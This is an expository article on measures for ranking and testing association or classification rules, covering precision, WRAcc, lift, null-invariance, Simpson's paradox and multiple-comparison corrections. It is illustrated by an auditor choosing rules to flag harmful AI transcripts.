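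The amount of data also affects the settings differently. Suppose the auditor collects ten times as many transcripts and every count in the example grows tenfold. Linear cost, relative cost, F-beta and the Klösgen measure still put the same rule first at any given setting. The *m*-estimate may not, because *m* is a number of examples. At *m* = 20, the middle rule wins in the original data, but the narrow rule wins in the larger collection, where it rests on 100 harmful transcripts instead of ten. The *m*-estimate is therefore partly a precaution against small samples, and matters less as evidence accumulates. The same is true of *g*, which Gamberger and Lavrač advise users to adjust to the size of the dataset and the share of targets in it. The suggested values on their public server were between 0.1 and 100 for datasets of up to 250 examples.

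### The settings that predict best

Janssen and Fürnkranz looked for the best settings by experiment. They wrote a simple covering rule learner, which learns one rule at a time. It starts with a rule that covers everything and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest score. When it can't refine the rule further, it returns the best-scoring rule it found, removes every example that rule covers, and starts again on the rest. It stops when no target examples are left, or when the best new rule covers at least as many non-target examples as target ones. They left out the pruning that most such programs use, so that the measure alone would determine how general the rules were.

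They tuned five adjustable measures on 27 public datasets and kept another 30 for validation. For each setting, they trained the learner on nine tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. They began with widely spaced settings, then searched more finely around the best ones. The table shows the rule sets' average accuracy and average number of conditions on the validation data.

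| Measure | Best setting | Accuracy, tuning data | Accuracy, validation data | Conditions per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | *r* = 0.342 | 85.6% | 78.9% | 25 |
| *m*-estimate | *m* = 22.466 | 85.9% | 78.7% | 46 |
| Klösgen | ω = 0.4323 | 84.8% | 78.5% | 62 |
| F-beta | β = 0.5 | 84.1% | 78.1% | 52 |
| Correlation | none | 83.7% | 77.6% | 47 |
| Laplace estimate | none | 82.3% | 76.9% | 117 |
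| Precision | none | 82.4% | 76.2% | 128 |
| Linear cost | *c* = 0.437 | 82.6% | 76.1% | 123 |
| WRAcc | none | 82.9% | 75.8% | 12 |
| Accuracy | none | 82.2% | 75.7% | 99 |

Precision and WRAcc did poorly for opposite reasons. Precision overfitted, producing long lists of specific rules that matched chance patterns in the training data. WRAcc over-generalised, and its rule sets were about a tenth as long. The best settings lie between the two but lean toward precision. At *r* = 0.342, a rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate offsets a gain of about 1.9 points in recall, compared with exactly one point under WRAcc.

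The results held up fairly well on the validation data. Accuracy was lower throughout, mainly because these datasets were harder, since it also fell for JRip, an established rule learner used for comparison. The order of the measures stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The tuned *m*-estimate beat precision on 24 of the 30 datasets. The tuned relative cost measure beat WRAcc on 20, lost on six and tied on four. JRip moved from fourth on the tuning data to first on the validation data, where its accuracy was 79.0%, which suggests the tuning had overfitted a little.

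The settings transferred less well to other programs. Janssen and Fürnkranz put the tuned measures into JRip and into CN2, the program that made the Laplace estimate popular, and ran them on 28 of the validation datasets. None of the measures improved on JRip's own. In CN2, only the Klösgen measure beat the built-in one, by about 0.3 percentage points. The exact settings therefore seem partly specific to the learner on which they were tuned.

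A second experiment gives some further support to the general preference for precision. Janssen and Fürnkranz recorded 87,380 finished and half-built rules, then fitted models to predict a rule's precision on new data from its counts. They used these models as measures inside the learner instead of tuning a known formula. The best reached 78.9% on the validation data, about the same as the tuned formulas, and the learned measures also penalised false positives heavily.

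Only about three percentage points of accuracy separate the best and worst measures in the table, while the number of conditions varies by a factor of ten. WRAcc came within half a point of precision's accuracy with 12 conditions instead of 128. For a person who has to read the rules, the smaller number of conditions may matter more than the half point.

The auditor also can't choose a rule just from the advice to "lean toward precision". Four of the five tuned settings put the middle rule first, but the relative cost measure, which had the highest validation accuracy of the five, puts the broad rule first. In the auditor's data, one percentage point of false-positive rate is 98 harmless transcripts, while one point of recall is only two harmful ones. A setting of *r* = 0.342 therefore treats one more harmful transcript as worth about 25 more harmless ones, which is above the crossover at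 21. The same setting would be much stricter if harmful and harmless transcripts were equally common, because it would then take almost two harmful transcripts to make up for each harmless one.

### When no later rule will fill the gap

Janssen and Fürnkranz suggest that precision deserved the extra weight because later rules in a covering learner can pick up the target examples that an early rule misses but can't undo its false positives. A false positive remains because the program predicts the target whenever any rule applies.

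The auditor's narrow rule covers ten harmful transcripts and no harmless ones. Twelve such rules, each covering different transcripts, would find the same 120 harmful transcripts as the middle rule without its 80 false alarms. Preferring narrow rules makes sense if the search can find all twelve and someone will use them together.

Data in which each example can have several labels, such as radiology reports that mention several conditions, provide further evidence for this. Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019), in *On the Trade-off Between Consistency and Coverage in Multi-label Rule Learning Heuristics*, generated at least 300,000 candidate rules per dataset and built rule sets from the same candidates in 400 ways, combining 20 values of *m* with 20 levels of filtering. The rule sets with the highest F1 came from small values of *m*, which favour precise rules, because the set as a whole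 could supply the coverage. Choosing each rule by its own F1 did not produce the best sets. When the goal was recall, a large *m* with no filtering worked best. In one example, a rule set built with *m* = 16 did well on F1, while one built with *m* = 262,144 had high recall.

Rapp and colleagues found that choosing each rule by its precision alone did not give the most precise rule sets on new data, so precision can be given too much weight even when it is the goal.

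The argument from later rules doesn't carry over to a reader who sees a single explanation. An auditor who reads only the narrow rule knows about 5% of the harmful transcripts, however many good rules the program could have found next. The argument about false positives weakens if a person checks each transcript that the rule picks out, because a false alarm then takes reading time but doesn't become a wrong prediction. If a program instead blocks every output that meets the condition, no later step corrects a false positive, and the case for precision is as strong as it was in the experiment.

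When a reader sees a few explanations, how much precision to give up for generality depends on whether the explanations complement one another. Three precise rules about different kinds of failure may together give a useful account, but the three highest-scoring rules may be versions of the same one. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) lists this redundancy among the main problems of reporting the top few subgroups.

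Subgroup discovery is closer to reading explanations one by one, because each rule has to be informative on its own. A tiny group with perfect precision therefore doesn't deserve a high rank, and the usual measures, including WRAcc, reward a group's size as well as its deviation from the whole dataset.

Gamberger and Lavrač also object to the covering method. After the first few rounds, the program learns from the examples that earlier rules left uncovered. A later rule may describe those examples well but give little information about the population, which subgroup discovery aims to describe.

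Janssen and Fürnkranz agree that WRAcc can suit description even though it did badly at prediction. They had expected some of the success of Klösgen measures in subgroup discovery to carry over, and the poor results for ω above 1 surprised them. But their experiment scored whole rule sets by their predictions and didn't measure how much a person learns from one rule, so it doesn't show that WRAcc is the right choice for description either. The argument for WRAcc is that a rule read alone needs coverage of its own. This is a reason to give coverage some weight, but not a reason to choose ω = 1 over, say, 0.8, and those two settings choose different rules for the auditor.

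### Keeping more than one rule

A program can avoid choosing a setting by reporting every rule that would be best under some reasonable setting. The least restrictive way is to remove only the rules that another rule dominates. One rule dominates another if it covers at least as many target examples and no more non-target ones, and is better on at least one of these counts. The remaining rules form the Pareto front. The narrow rule dominates the tiny one, so the auditor's front consists of the narrow, middle and broad rules.

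Szczęch's *Multicriteria Attractiveness Evaluation of Decision and Association Rules* explains why these two counts should be compared. The front contains the best rule under any measure whose score never falls when *a* or *d* increases and never rises when *b* or *c* does. A user can therefore discard every rule off the front before choosing one of these measures. The Klösgen measure with ω = 2 doesn't meet this condition because extra false positives can raise its score, so the rule it ranks highest may lie off the front.

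The convex hull is a stricter filter. On the coverage plot, it is the outline an elastic band would form if stretched around all the rules and the corner points for covering nothing and covering everything. Fürnkranz and Flach point out that any rule that is best under some linear cost lies on this hull.

A rule can be on the Pareto front without being the best choice under any linear weighting of harmful against harmless transcripts. Suppose a fifth rule covers 130 harmful and 400 harmless transcripts. It is on the front because it finds more harmful transcripts than the middle rule and covers fewer harmless ones than the broad rule. But moving from the middle rule to the fifth adds 32 harmless transcripts for each extra harmful one, while moving from the fifth to the broad rule adds only about 18. An auditor willing to accept 32 would also accept 18 and choose the broad rule, and one unwilling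 to accept 32 would prefer the middle rule to the fifth.

A limited budget doesn't make the fifth rule necessary for choosing which transcripts to read. If the auditor can read only about 600, the broad rule selects too many, at 1,500, while the fifth rule selects 530, of which 130 are harmful. But the auditor could instead apply the broad rule to a random 31% of the collection and the middle rule to the rest. This would select about 600 transcripts, of which about 138 would be harmful on average. Mixing two rules in this way can reach any point on the line between them, so the hull is enough for deciding which transcripts to read. It may not be enough for an explanation, because a random mixture of two rules doesn't describe anything. Someone who wants one readable statement with a recall of at least 65% has a good reason to keep the fifth rule.

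Once the hull is known, the choice depends on how many false alarms the auditor would accept to avoid one missed case. The slope of each edge gives the number at which the best rule changes. For the auditor's original four rules, two of the edges give the limits already worked out for the middle rule, about 0.7 and 21 false alarms per missed case. The remaining edge runs from the broad rule to the corner where the auditor reads all 10,000 transcripts. Reading everything would find the last 20 harmful transcripts but add 8,480 harmless ones, so it becomes the best choice only when one missed case is worse than 424 false alarms. An auditor can use these ranges with only a rough estimate, since "somewhere between 2 and 10" is enough to choose the middle rule.

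The hull depends on only two counts, and a reader may care about more. Gamberger and Lavrač worked with a medical expert on records of 238 patients, about half of whom had coronary heart disease. They varied *g* from 0.5 to 100 and showed the expert 15 to 20 rules for each of three stages of diagnosis. The expert chose five rules, which came from settings of *g* between 8 and 14. All five were close to the hull, but none was on it. At the laboratory stage, seven rules lay on the hull, one of which combined five conditions, including uric acid and glucose levels. The expert instead chose two rules with three conditions each, partly because they needed only inexpensive tests. One of these rules was that patients over 53 with high cholesterol and a body mass index below 30 are at risk. It covered 29% of the patients with the disease and 9% of those without it.

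A program that reported only the rules on the hull would have left out all five of the expert's choices. If it had also reported rules a short distance below the hull, it would have included all five, but the list would have been longer.

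## When does a measure put a bad rule first?

The auditor's four rules all do better than chance, so even the worst of them has some use. But a search through thousands of candidates also finds rules that do worse than chance, rules supported by only one transcript, and rules that seem to work only because the data mix two kinds of transcript. Each common measure ranks some bad rules highly, and we can usually tell which ones from its formula.

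### High precision, worse than chance

*Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) gives an example that textbooks still use. Of every 100 baskets at a grocery store, 25 contain tea, 90 contain coffee and 20 contain both. The rule "if tea, then coffee" has a high precision, 80%, but tea buyers are less likely to buy coffee than customers overall (90%) or customers who don't buy tea (93%). The rule's lift is 0.89.

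A cutoff on precision can also throw out good rules. *Association Analysis*, a chapter of a textbook co-written by the data miners Tan and Kumar, gives an example in which 200 of 1,000 people drink tea, 120 use honey and 100 do both. The rule "if tea, then honey" has a precision of only 50%, but just 2.5% of people who don't drink tea use honey, and the lift is 4.2. A cutoff of 70% would reject this rule and keep the chapter's own version of the coffee rule, whose precision of 75% is below the base rate of 80%.

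Hämäläinen and Webb report an extreme case from 2006, when Webb searched Covtype, a benchmark dataset about forest land, for rules with high support and confidence. The top 197,183,686 rules were all negative dependencies, meaning that their precision was below the base rate. The dataset's structure probably explains much of this. Many of its columns record whether a plot has a particular soil type, and most plots lack any given type. Suppose 1% of plots have soil A and another 1% have soil B. The rule "if not A, then not B" covers 99% of plots with a precision of 98.99%, which is slightly below the 99% base rate for "not B".

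An auditor who ranks rules about one target avoids this problem, but a fixed cutoff can still mislead. Requiring 50% precision would remove the broad rule, even though the transcripts it matches are harmful six times as often as average. The risk is greater when someone compares explanations of different neurons. If a neuron is active on 90% of tokens, an explanation with 88% precision is less precise than choosing tokens at random.

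In *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, Hahsler and Hornik (2018) examined how much the base rate matters in practice. They compared a month of sales from a grocery store, with 9,835 transactions and 169 product categories, with simulated data in which each category was about as common but occurred independently of the others. In both datasets, precision rose with the frequency of the target item. In the real data, this frequency was the main influence on precision.

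### Lift and its moving ceiling

Lift corrects for the base rate, but it can give very high scores to poor rules about rare targets. Suppose one of the auditor's 10,000 transcripts contains an unrelated oddity, and a rule that covers ten transcripts happens to cover that one. The rule's precision is 10% and the base rate is 0.01%, so its lift is 1,000. A perfect rule for the 200 harmful transcripts would have a lift of only 50.

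Hahsler and Hornik found the same thing in the grocery data, where the extreme lifts came from pairs of very rare items that occurred together once by chance. Even after they ignored pairs found in fewer than 0.1% of transactions, 50 rules in the simulated data had a lift above 2, though that data contained no real associations. The rules with the highest lift always had support close to the minimum, so a small change in that threshold would change which rules rank highest.

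One remedy is to add a small constant to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. *Selecting the Right Correlation Measure for Binary Data* (Duan, Street and colleagues, 2014) describes a measure of this kind that analysts use on medical safety reports. Adding 0.5 to each count reduces the tiny rule's lift from 50 to 4.6 and the narrow rule's from 50 to 15. The middle rule's lift falls only from 30 to 27, so it now ranks first.

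The maximum possible lift also differs from rule to rule. It is 1 divided by the coverage or 1 divided by the base rate, whichever is smaller. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) compares two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. One covers half the data, so its lift can't exceed 2. The other covers a tenth, so its lift could be as high as 10 if the target is rare enough. Both conditions nearly double the rate of the target, but only the first rule is close to the maximum for its coverage.

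They propose a standardised lift, which rescales each score to the range that the rule could have reached. If the lowest possible lift is zero, the standardised lift is the lift divided by its highest possible value, which gives 0.975 and 0.195 for the two rules. This quotient always equals the rule's precision or its recall, whichever is higher, so the auditor's tiny and narrow rules score 1, the broad rule 0.9 and the middle rule 0.6. A rule that covers every transcript except one harmless one also scores 1, so standardising lift creates a new way for a bad rule to come first.

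Correlation also has a ceiling, which is below 1 unless the two events are equally common. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) illustrates this with records of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Two of the 199 vaccinated patients died (1%), as did 19 of the 158 unvaccinated ones (12%), yet the correlation between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23. It could not have reached 1, because 199 patients had been vaccinated while 336 recovered. Similarly, the narrow rule's correlation of 0.22 is the highest that any rule covering ten of the auditor's transcripts could have.

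Pohle and colleagues recommend measures without this ceiling, such as Yule's Q, which is (*ad − bc*)/(*ad + bc*) and equals 0.86 for the smallpox data. Q equals 1 whenever one event contains the other, so the tiny and narrow rules both get a perfect score. The middle rule scores 0.99 and the broad rule 0.97, so Q hardly helps the auditor choose. They also point out that correlation suits a different task, measuring how close two events are to being the same event. That is the task when an explanation is meant to pick out a neuron's activity or the harmful transcripts. The ceiling on correlation is then an advantage, because a rule that covers only a few of the target examples shouldn't get a perfect score.

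### Empty rules, pure rules and large samples

A rule that covers nothing has an accuracy of 98%. A rule that covers only ten transcripts, all harmless, is wrong about every one of them but still has an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 86.6% for the broad rule. In general, a rule is more accurate than one that covers nothing only if its precision is above 50%, and many useful warnings about rare events have lower precision than that.

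Conviction can rank a trivial rule above an excellent one because it is infinite for any rule with no false alarms, however few transcripts the rule covers. A rule that covered 190 harmful transcripts and one harmless one would find 95% of the harmful transcripts, but its conviction would be only 187. Precision and lift would also rank the trivial rule higher, but conviction's infinite scores also make it impossible to average over rules.

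Chi-square ignores the direction of an association, so it can rank a rule highly because the rule covers unusually few harmful transcripts. Suppose a rule covers 8,000 of the auditor's transcripts and none is harmful, when the expected number is 160. The rule's chi-square is 816, well above the narrow rule's 490, but an auditor could use the rule only to find transcripts that are safe to skip. Brin and colleagues chose chi-square partly because it detects such negative patterns, such as types of electrical wiring that go with fewer fires, and they advised reporting a second measure alongside chi-square. Duan and colleagues give their simplified version of chi-square a minus sign when the observed count is below the expected one.

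Chi-square also grows with sample size, so it can rank a nearly useless rule highly when the rules come from datasets of different sizes. Suppose a rule covers half of all transcripts with a precision of 2.2%, against the base rate of 2%. In 10,000 transcripts its chi-square is 2.0, which is below 3.84, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. In a million transcripts with the same proportions, it is 204. The larger sample gives strong evidence that the difference is real, but the difference is still too small to make the rule much use. Chi-square would nevertheless rank it above the tiny rule, which scores 98 in the original data.

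### Adding transcripts that no rule covers

The auditor now adds 90,000 harmless transcripts to the collection, and none of the four rules covers any of them. The base rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the middle rule's scores change as follows.

| Measure | 10,000 transcripts | 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.43 |
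| Correlation | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| Conviction | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Accuracy | 98.40% | 99.84% |
| WRAcc | 0.0116 | 0.0012 |
| Lift | 30 | 300 |
| Chi-square | 3,503 | 35,904 |

The first four measures don't use *d*, the number of examples with neither condition nor target, so they stay the same. Data miners call such measures null-invariant. Lift rises by 0.003 for every transcript added, and *Rate of Change Analysis for Interestingness Measures* (Sudarsanam, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) points out that this growth never levels off. Correlation isn't null-invariant either, but as *d* increases it approaches the square root of the product of precision and recall, also called the cosine measure. The middle rule is already close to its limit of 0.60.

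Null-invariance is useful when the number of irrelevant examples is arbitrary. The 90,000 transcripts might come from a spelling checker in which the harmful behaviour can't occur. Including them would then multiply the lift of every rule by ten, but the auditor would learn nothing new. *Association Analysis* similarly argues that adding articles about ice fishing to a collection of papers shouldn't change the association between the words "data" and "mining".

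Duan and colleagues disagree, arguing that if ice-fishing articles come to dominate the collection, the few papers on data mining become background noise and the association should weaken. WRAcc does fall in this case, but lift rises. One side seems to be asking how closely two words go together where either appears, and the other how much their association matters in the whole collection.

A null-invariant measure can also fail to show that a rule carries no information. If the middle rule still covers 120 harmful and 80 harmless transcripts and misses 80 harmful ones, but only 53 other transcripts exist, the base rate is 60%. That equals the rule's precision, so the rule does no better than chance, yet its F1 is still 0.60. *Association Analysis* includes a table in which a rule's precision is 97% and the base rate is 96%. IoU ranks this table first out of ten, while lift ranks it ninth.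 F1 and IoU are therefore fairly safe when the target is rare, but someone who uses them for a neuron that is active most of the time should compare each score with that of a rule that covers everything.

Null-invariant measures also differ from one another on unbalanced rules, which cover many more or many fewer examples than have the target. *Re-examination of interestingness measures in pattern mining* shows that a group of these measures are all the same general type of average, taken over precision and recall, so their values always fall in the same order. For the broad rule, with precision of 12% and recall of 90%, the lower of the two is 0.12, the harmonic mean (F1) is 0.21, the geometric mean (cosine) is 0.33, the ordinary average is 0.51 and the higher of the two is 0.90. All five are 0.60 for the middle rule. The ordinary average gives even the tiny rule almost the same value as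 the broad one.

The paper therefore proposes a separate imbalance ratio, which is the difference between *b* and *c* divided by *a + b + c*. It is 0 for the middle rule, 0.86 for the broad rule and 0.95 for the narrow rule. Reporting it beside an average would show readers when a rule and its target differ greatly in size.

### When an association reverses within groups

A rule can look good in a whole dataset and fail in every part of it, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Association Analysis* gives an example with 300 customers. Of those who bought a high-definition television, 55% also bought an exercise machine, compared with 45% of the others. But television buyers were slightly less likely to buy an exercise machine among both college students (10% versus 12%) and working adults (57.6% versus 58.1%). They had the higher rate overall because 94% of them were working adults,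 compared with 72% of the other customers, and working adults bought exercise machines far more often than students did.

The same could be true of the broad rule. Suppose its condition is that the transcript mentions a file, and that the collection consists of agent tasks and short chats:

| | Covered | Harmful among them | Not covered | Harmful among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1,400 | 180 (12.9%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
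| Short chats | 100 | 0 (0%) | 8,400 | 5 (0.06%) |
| All transcripts | 1,500 | 180 (12%) | 8,500 | 20 (0.24%) |

The bottom row is the broad rule's original table, which gives a lift of 6. But within each kind of transcript, those that mention a file are harmful slightly less often than the rest. The rule works only because agent tasks tend to mention files and most of the harm happens in agent tasks.

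None of the measures discussed so far can detect this, since they use only the four counts for the whole collection. An auditor looking for transcripts to read can still use the rule to find 180 of the 200 harmful ones, although the condition "is an agent task" would find 195 in the same number of transcripts. But it would be wrong to conclude from the rule that mentioning files makes the model misbehave. The textbook recommends splitting the data by likely confounders, such as a store's location or a patient's age, and checking the rule in each part. The auditor has to choose those confounders using knowledge that isn't in the table.

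### Lists of desirable properties

Data miners have tried to rule out bad measures in advance by listing properties a good one should have. Shaikh and colleagues set out three conditions that Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed in 1991. The measure should have a fixed value, such as zero, when condition and target are independent. It should rise with the number of covered target examples if coverage and base rate stay the same. It should fall if coverage or the base rate rises while everything else, including the number of covered target examples, stays the same.

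Tan, Kumar and Srivastava added five more properties in 2002, shown in the last five rows of the next table. These properties mainly help tell measures apart, and a user may not want all of them. The table also includes the odds ratio, *ad*/(*bc*).

| Property | Precision | Lift | WRAcc | F1 and IoU | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value at independence | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
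| Rises with covered target examples | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls as coverage or base rate rises | coverage only | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same if condition and target change places | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes sign if "condition" becomes "no condition" | no | no | yes | no | yes | its logarithm does |
| Same if both are replaced by their opposites | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
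| Null-invariant | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Same if a row or column is multiplied by a constant | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The property in the last row matters when the sample has a different mix from the population. When the auditor keeps only 200 of the harmless transcripts, as in the earlier example, the broad rule's precision rises sharply, but its odds ratio stays at about 58. According to *Association Analysis*, medical researchers often prefer the odds ratio because the share of sick people in a study depends on how the researchers recruited participants.

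Replacing both parts of a rule with their opposites is harmless if "yes" and "no" are equally meaningful, as in a true/false quiz. It makes less sense for words in documents, where the absence of both words is weak evidence of how they are related. The replacement can change the score a lot. In one of the textbook's examples, lift is 1.02 for a pair of common items and 4.08 for their opposites, though the correlation is the same for both.

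Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, compared 21 measures on these properties and concluded that each was useful for some applications but not others. The ten tables in *Association Analysis* show how much the rankings can differ. A rule with a precision of 99% and a base rate of 85% comes first on correlation but sixth on lift. The rule that comes first on lift has a precision of 2.4% and comes last on correlation.

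Tan, Kumar and Srivastava also found two situations in which many of the measures agree. One is after a program removes patterns with low support. Tan and Kumar (2000), in *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns*, had already found that this mostly removes uncorrelated and negatively correlated patterns, and that precision, the Laplace estimate and several other measures behave much like correlation at the levels of support typical in practice. The auditor's rules are fairly consistent with these findings. Five of the twelve measures from the earlier comparison rank the middle rule first among all four. If the auditor requires at least 50 harmful transcripts, which removes the two small rules, nine of the twelve rank the middle rule first. Recall, WRAcc and leverage still rank the broad rule first.

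The Covtype result shows that a minimum support doesn't always remove negative patterns. It removes them when the items are rare, because two rare items that are negatively related hardly ever occur together. But common items such as tea and coffee can appear together in 20% of baskets and still be negatively related. A minimum support can also remove important patterns. In the census data that *Association Analysis* describes, 1,735 of 2,113 items occur in fewer than 1% of records. A high threshold would exclude these items, while a low one would admit thousands of uninformative pairs that link a rare item to one found in nearly every record.

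The measures also agree after table standardisation, which multiplies the rows and columns by constants until the totals are equal. This agreement is almost automatic, because a table with equal totals has only one number left to vary, and that number depends on the odds ratio. The auditor's tiny and narrow rules have an infinite odds ratio because they cover no harmless transcripts, so any measure that agrees with the odds ratio would rank them joint first.

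The lists of properties kept growing. *Combining Clustering techniques and Formal Concept Analysis to characterize Interestingness Measures* (2010) lists at least 18 properties. Critics have questioned how much these lists help. Duan and colleagues note that two measures with the same properties can rank patterns differently, and that Piatetsky-Shapiro's conditions exclude only five of the 18 measures they studied. They add two requirements. The first is that very rare patterns shouldn't be able to get unlimited scores, which lift fails and leverage meets. The second is that adding an unrelated item to a pattern should move its score towards the value at independence. Five measures meet both requirements and all three of Piatetsky-Shapiro's conditions.

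Sudarsanam and colleagues object that the usual properties don't capture how fast a score changes. They started from an earlier finding that a measure's properties had little relation to how it ranked rules on real data. They instead calculate how much each measure changes when one more example enters one cell of the table, both when the cell is empty and when its count is already very large. Of 50 measures, only three always respond in the right direction to the first example in any cell, and two of those, "novelty" and "Piatetsky-Shapiro", are names for leverage.

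These new properties match actual rankings better, though not perfectly. On 764 rules from census data, the 50 measures fell into two clusters based on how they ranked the rules. In the larger cluster, 34 of 36 measures respond, at least in some cases, to the first example that has both the condition and the target, compared with only 6 of 14 in the smaller cluster.

Even a complete list of properties might not settle which of two associations is stronger. Duan and colleagues ask readers to compare a condition that raises the probability of an event from 0.01% to 10% with one that raises it from 50% to 90%. Lift is higher for the rare event (1,000 versus 1.8), but the gain in precision is larger for the common one (40 percentage points versus 10). People disagree about which association is stronger, so Duan and colleagues tested only whether measures could separate real associations from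 unrelated items.

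## How much of a high score is luck after a search through many rules?

Few of the measures described so far adjust for small samples, and none adjusts for how many rules a search tried. The tiny rule's precision of 100% could be luck because it is based on only two transcripts, or because the auditor may have picked the rule out of thousands of candidates. The two problems need separate treatment, because a long search can easily turn up, by chance, a rule that looks convincing when tested alone.

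### Small samples

The tiny rule's precision is exactly 100% in the auditor's collection, but its precision on other transcripts from the same source is uncertain. A lower confidence bound gives the smallest true precision still reasonably compatible with the evidence. If the tiny rule's true precision were 22%, two covered transcripts would both be harmful about 5% of the time, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore 22%. The narrow rule's bound is 74%, because 0.74 to the tenth power is also about 0.05. The bound is 54% for the middle rule and 11% for the broad one.

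This calculation treats the transcripts as independent. If all ten of the narrow rule's transcripts came from one user repeating the same request, they would provide little more evidence than a single transcript.

Lift can also be high by chance. Hahsler and Hornik consider two unrelated sets of items, each found in 1% of 10,000 transactions. On average one transaction contains both, but there is a 26% chance that two or more do, which gives a lift of at least 2. They propose hyper-lift, which divides the observed count by a high percentile of the counts that chance would produce, instead of by the average. With the 99th percentile, hyper-lift is about 13 for the middle rule, 5 for the narrow one, 4 for the broad one and 2 for the tiny one, which ties for first on ordinary lift.

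### The best of many candidates

The bounds above apply to a rule that the auditor chose before looking at the data. Suppose the auditor searches through rules that each cover two random transcripts. The probability that both are harmful is 200/10,000 × 199/9,999, or 0.0004. Among 1,000 independent rules, 0.4 on average would have perfect precision by luck, and the chance of finding at least one is about one in three. Among 10,000 rules, the average is four. An auditor who finds the tiny rule after such a search has learned very little. The narrow rule is much less likely to be due to luck. The probability that ten random transcripts are all harmful is about 8 in a billion billion, so even a search through a trillion rules would be very unlikely to produce a rule like it by luck.

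Measures such as the Laplace estimate and the *m*-estimate lower the scores of rules that cover few examples, but they don't solve this problem. Webb (2007) points out in *Discovering Significant Patterns* that estimates of this type take no account of the size of the search.

*Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) showed how many false rules a search can find. Webb generated 100 artificial datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes/no variables set at random, so every rule in them was false. A program searched each dataset for the 1,000 rules with the highest leverage. It found 1,000 every time, even when each rule also had to pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. Some of the rules had a precision of almost 62%, against a base rate of about 50%. All of them had at least 320 supporting records, so a minimum support would have removed few of them.

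Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace several known failures of learning programs to picking the highest-scoring of many items without adjusting for the number compared. Suppose that every candidate rule covers 100 of the auditor's transcripts at random, so its true precision is 2%. The best of ten such rules will typically cover four harmful transcripts, the best of 1,000 eight, and the best of a million 12. A genuine rule of the same size with a true precision of 6% will usually beat the best of ten worthless rules, but it will almost always lose to the best of a million.

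A longer search can therefore end with a worse rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that more extensive search produced classifiers that predicted less accurately on many of the real-world datasets they examined. They proposed starting with a greedy search, which takes the most promising step each time, and widening it only until it meets a stopping criterion. The resulting rule sets were often more accurate than those from a purely greedy search or a moderately wide one.

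The effect of a wider search depends on the measure. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) found that precision and the odds ratio performed better with a wider search, while more complex measures performed worse. They recommended using one formula to judge whether a half-built rule is worth refining and another to judge the finished rule.

### Significance tests and their corrections

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result as good as the observed one. Imagine an urn with one ball for each transcript, 200 of them marked harmful, and draw as many balls as the rule covers. If the rule covers *n* of *N* transcripts, and *T* of the *N* are harmful, the probability of drawing exactly *k* harmful ones is

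C(*T*, *k*) × C(*N − T*, *n − k*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Adding up these probabilities for the observed *k* and every higher value gives the one-sided p-value. For the tiny rule this is the 0.0004 calculated above. A p-value is the probability of such a result if the rule carries no information. It is not the probability that the rule carries no information.

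A rule's p-value depends on the base rate of the target. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, give the example of a rule that covers five of 1,000 records, all with the target, when half of all records have it. Its p-value is 0.062 on a two-sided version of the test, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Five successes out of five are weaker evidence here than the auditor's two out of two, because the target is much more common.

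With a cutoff of 0.05, about 5% of worthless rules pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of rules in the search, which keeps the chance of accepting even one worthless rule at or below 5%. This holds however much the rules overlap. After a search through 1,000 rules, the cutoff is 0.00005 and the tiny rule fails, as it would after any search through more than 125 rules. The narrow rule would pass even after a search through a quadrillion rules.

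The same correction works for confidence bounds.

| Rule | Precision | Lower bound if chosen in advance | Lower bound after a search through 1,000 rules | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 100% | 22% | 0.7% | 0.0004 |
| Narrow | 100% | 74% | 37% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Middle | 60% | 54% | 46% | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Broad | 12% | 11% | 9% | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

After the correction, the tiny rule's bound is below the 2% base rate, and the middle rule's bound is higher than the narrow rule's. An auditor who wants a rule with reliably high precision might prefer the middle rule, even though its observed precision is 40 percentage points lower.

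Webb suspected that data miners had ignored this correction because they assumed no rule could survive it. In one set of retail data, there were 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules with up to five items in the condition, which made the cutoff about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Even so, 51 rules passed, compared with 65 when conditions could have only one item, so allowing more complex rules reduced the number of discoveries. In *Layered Critical Values* (2008), Webb recovered some of the lost rules by using different cutoffs in different parts of the search space, with the same strict limit on errors.

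The correction must count every rule the search could have returned, including those it discarded for low scores. In one of the random datasets, Webb found 12 rules with a support above 2,600 records. Dividing the cutoff by 12 would have let two false rules through, because the support filter had already selected rules with unusually many target examples. Filtering by coverage alone is safe, since coverage doesn't depend on which examples have the target.

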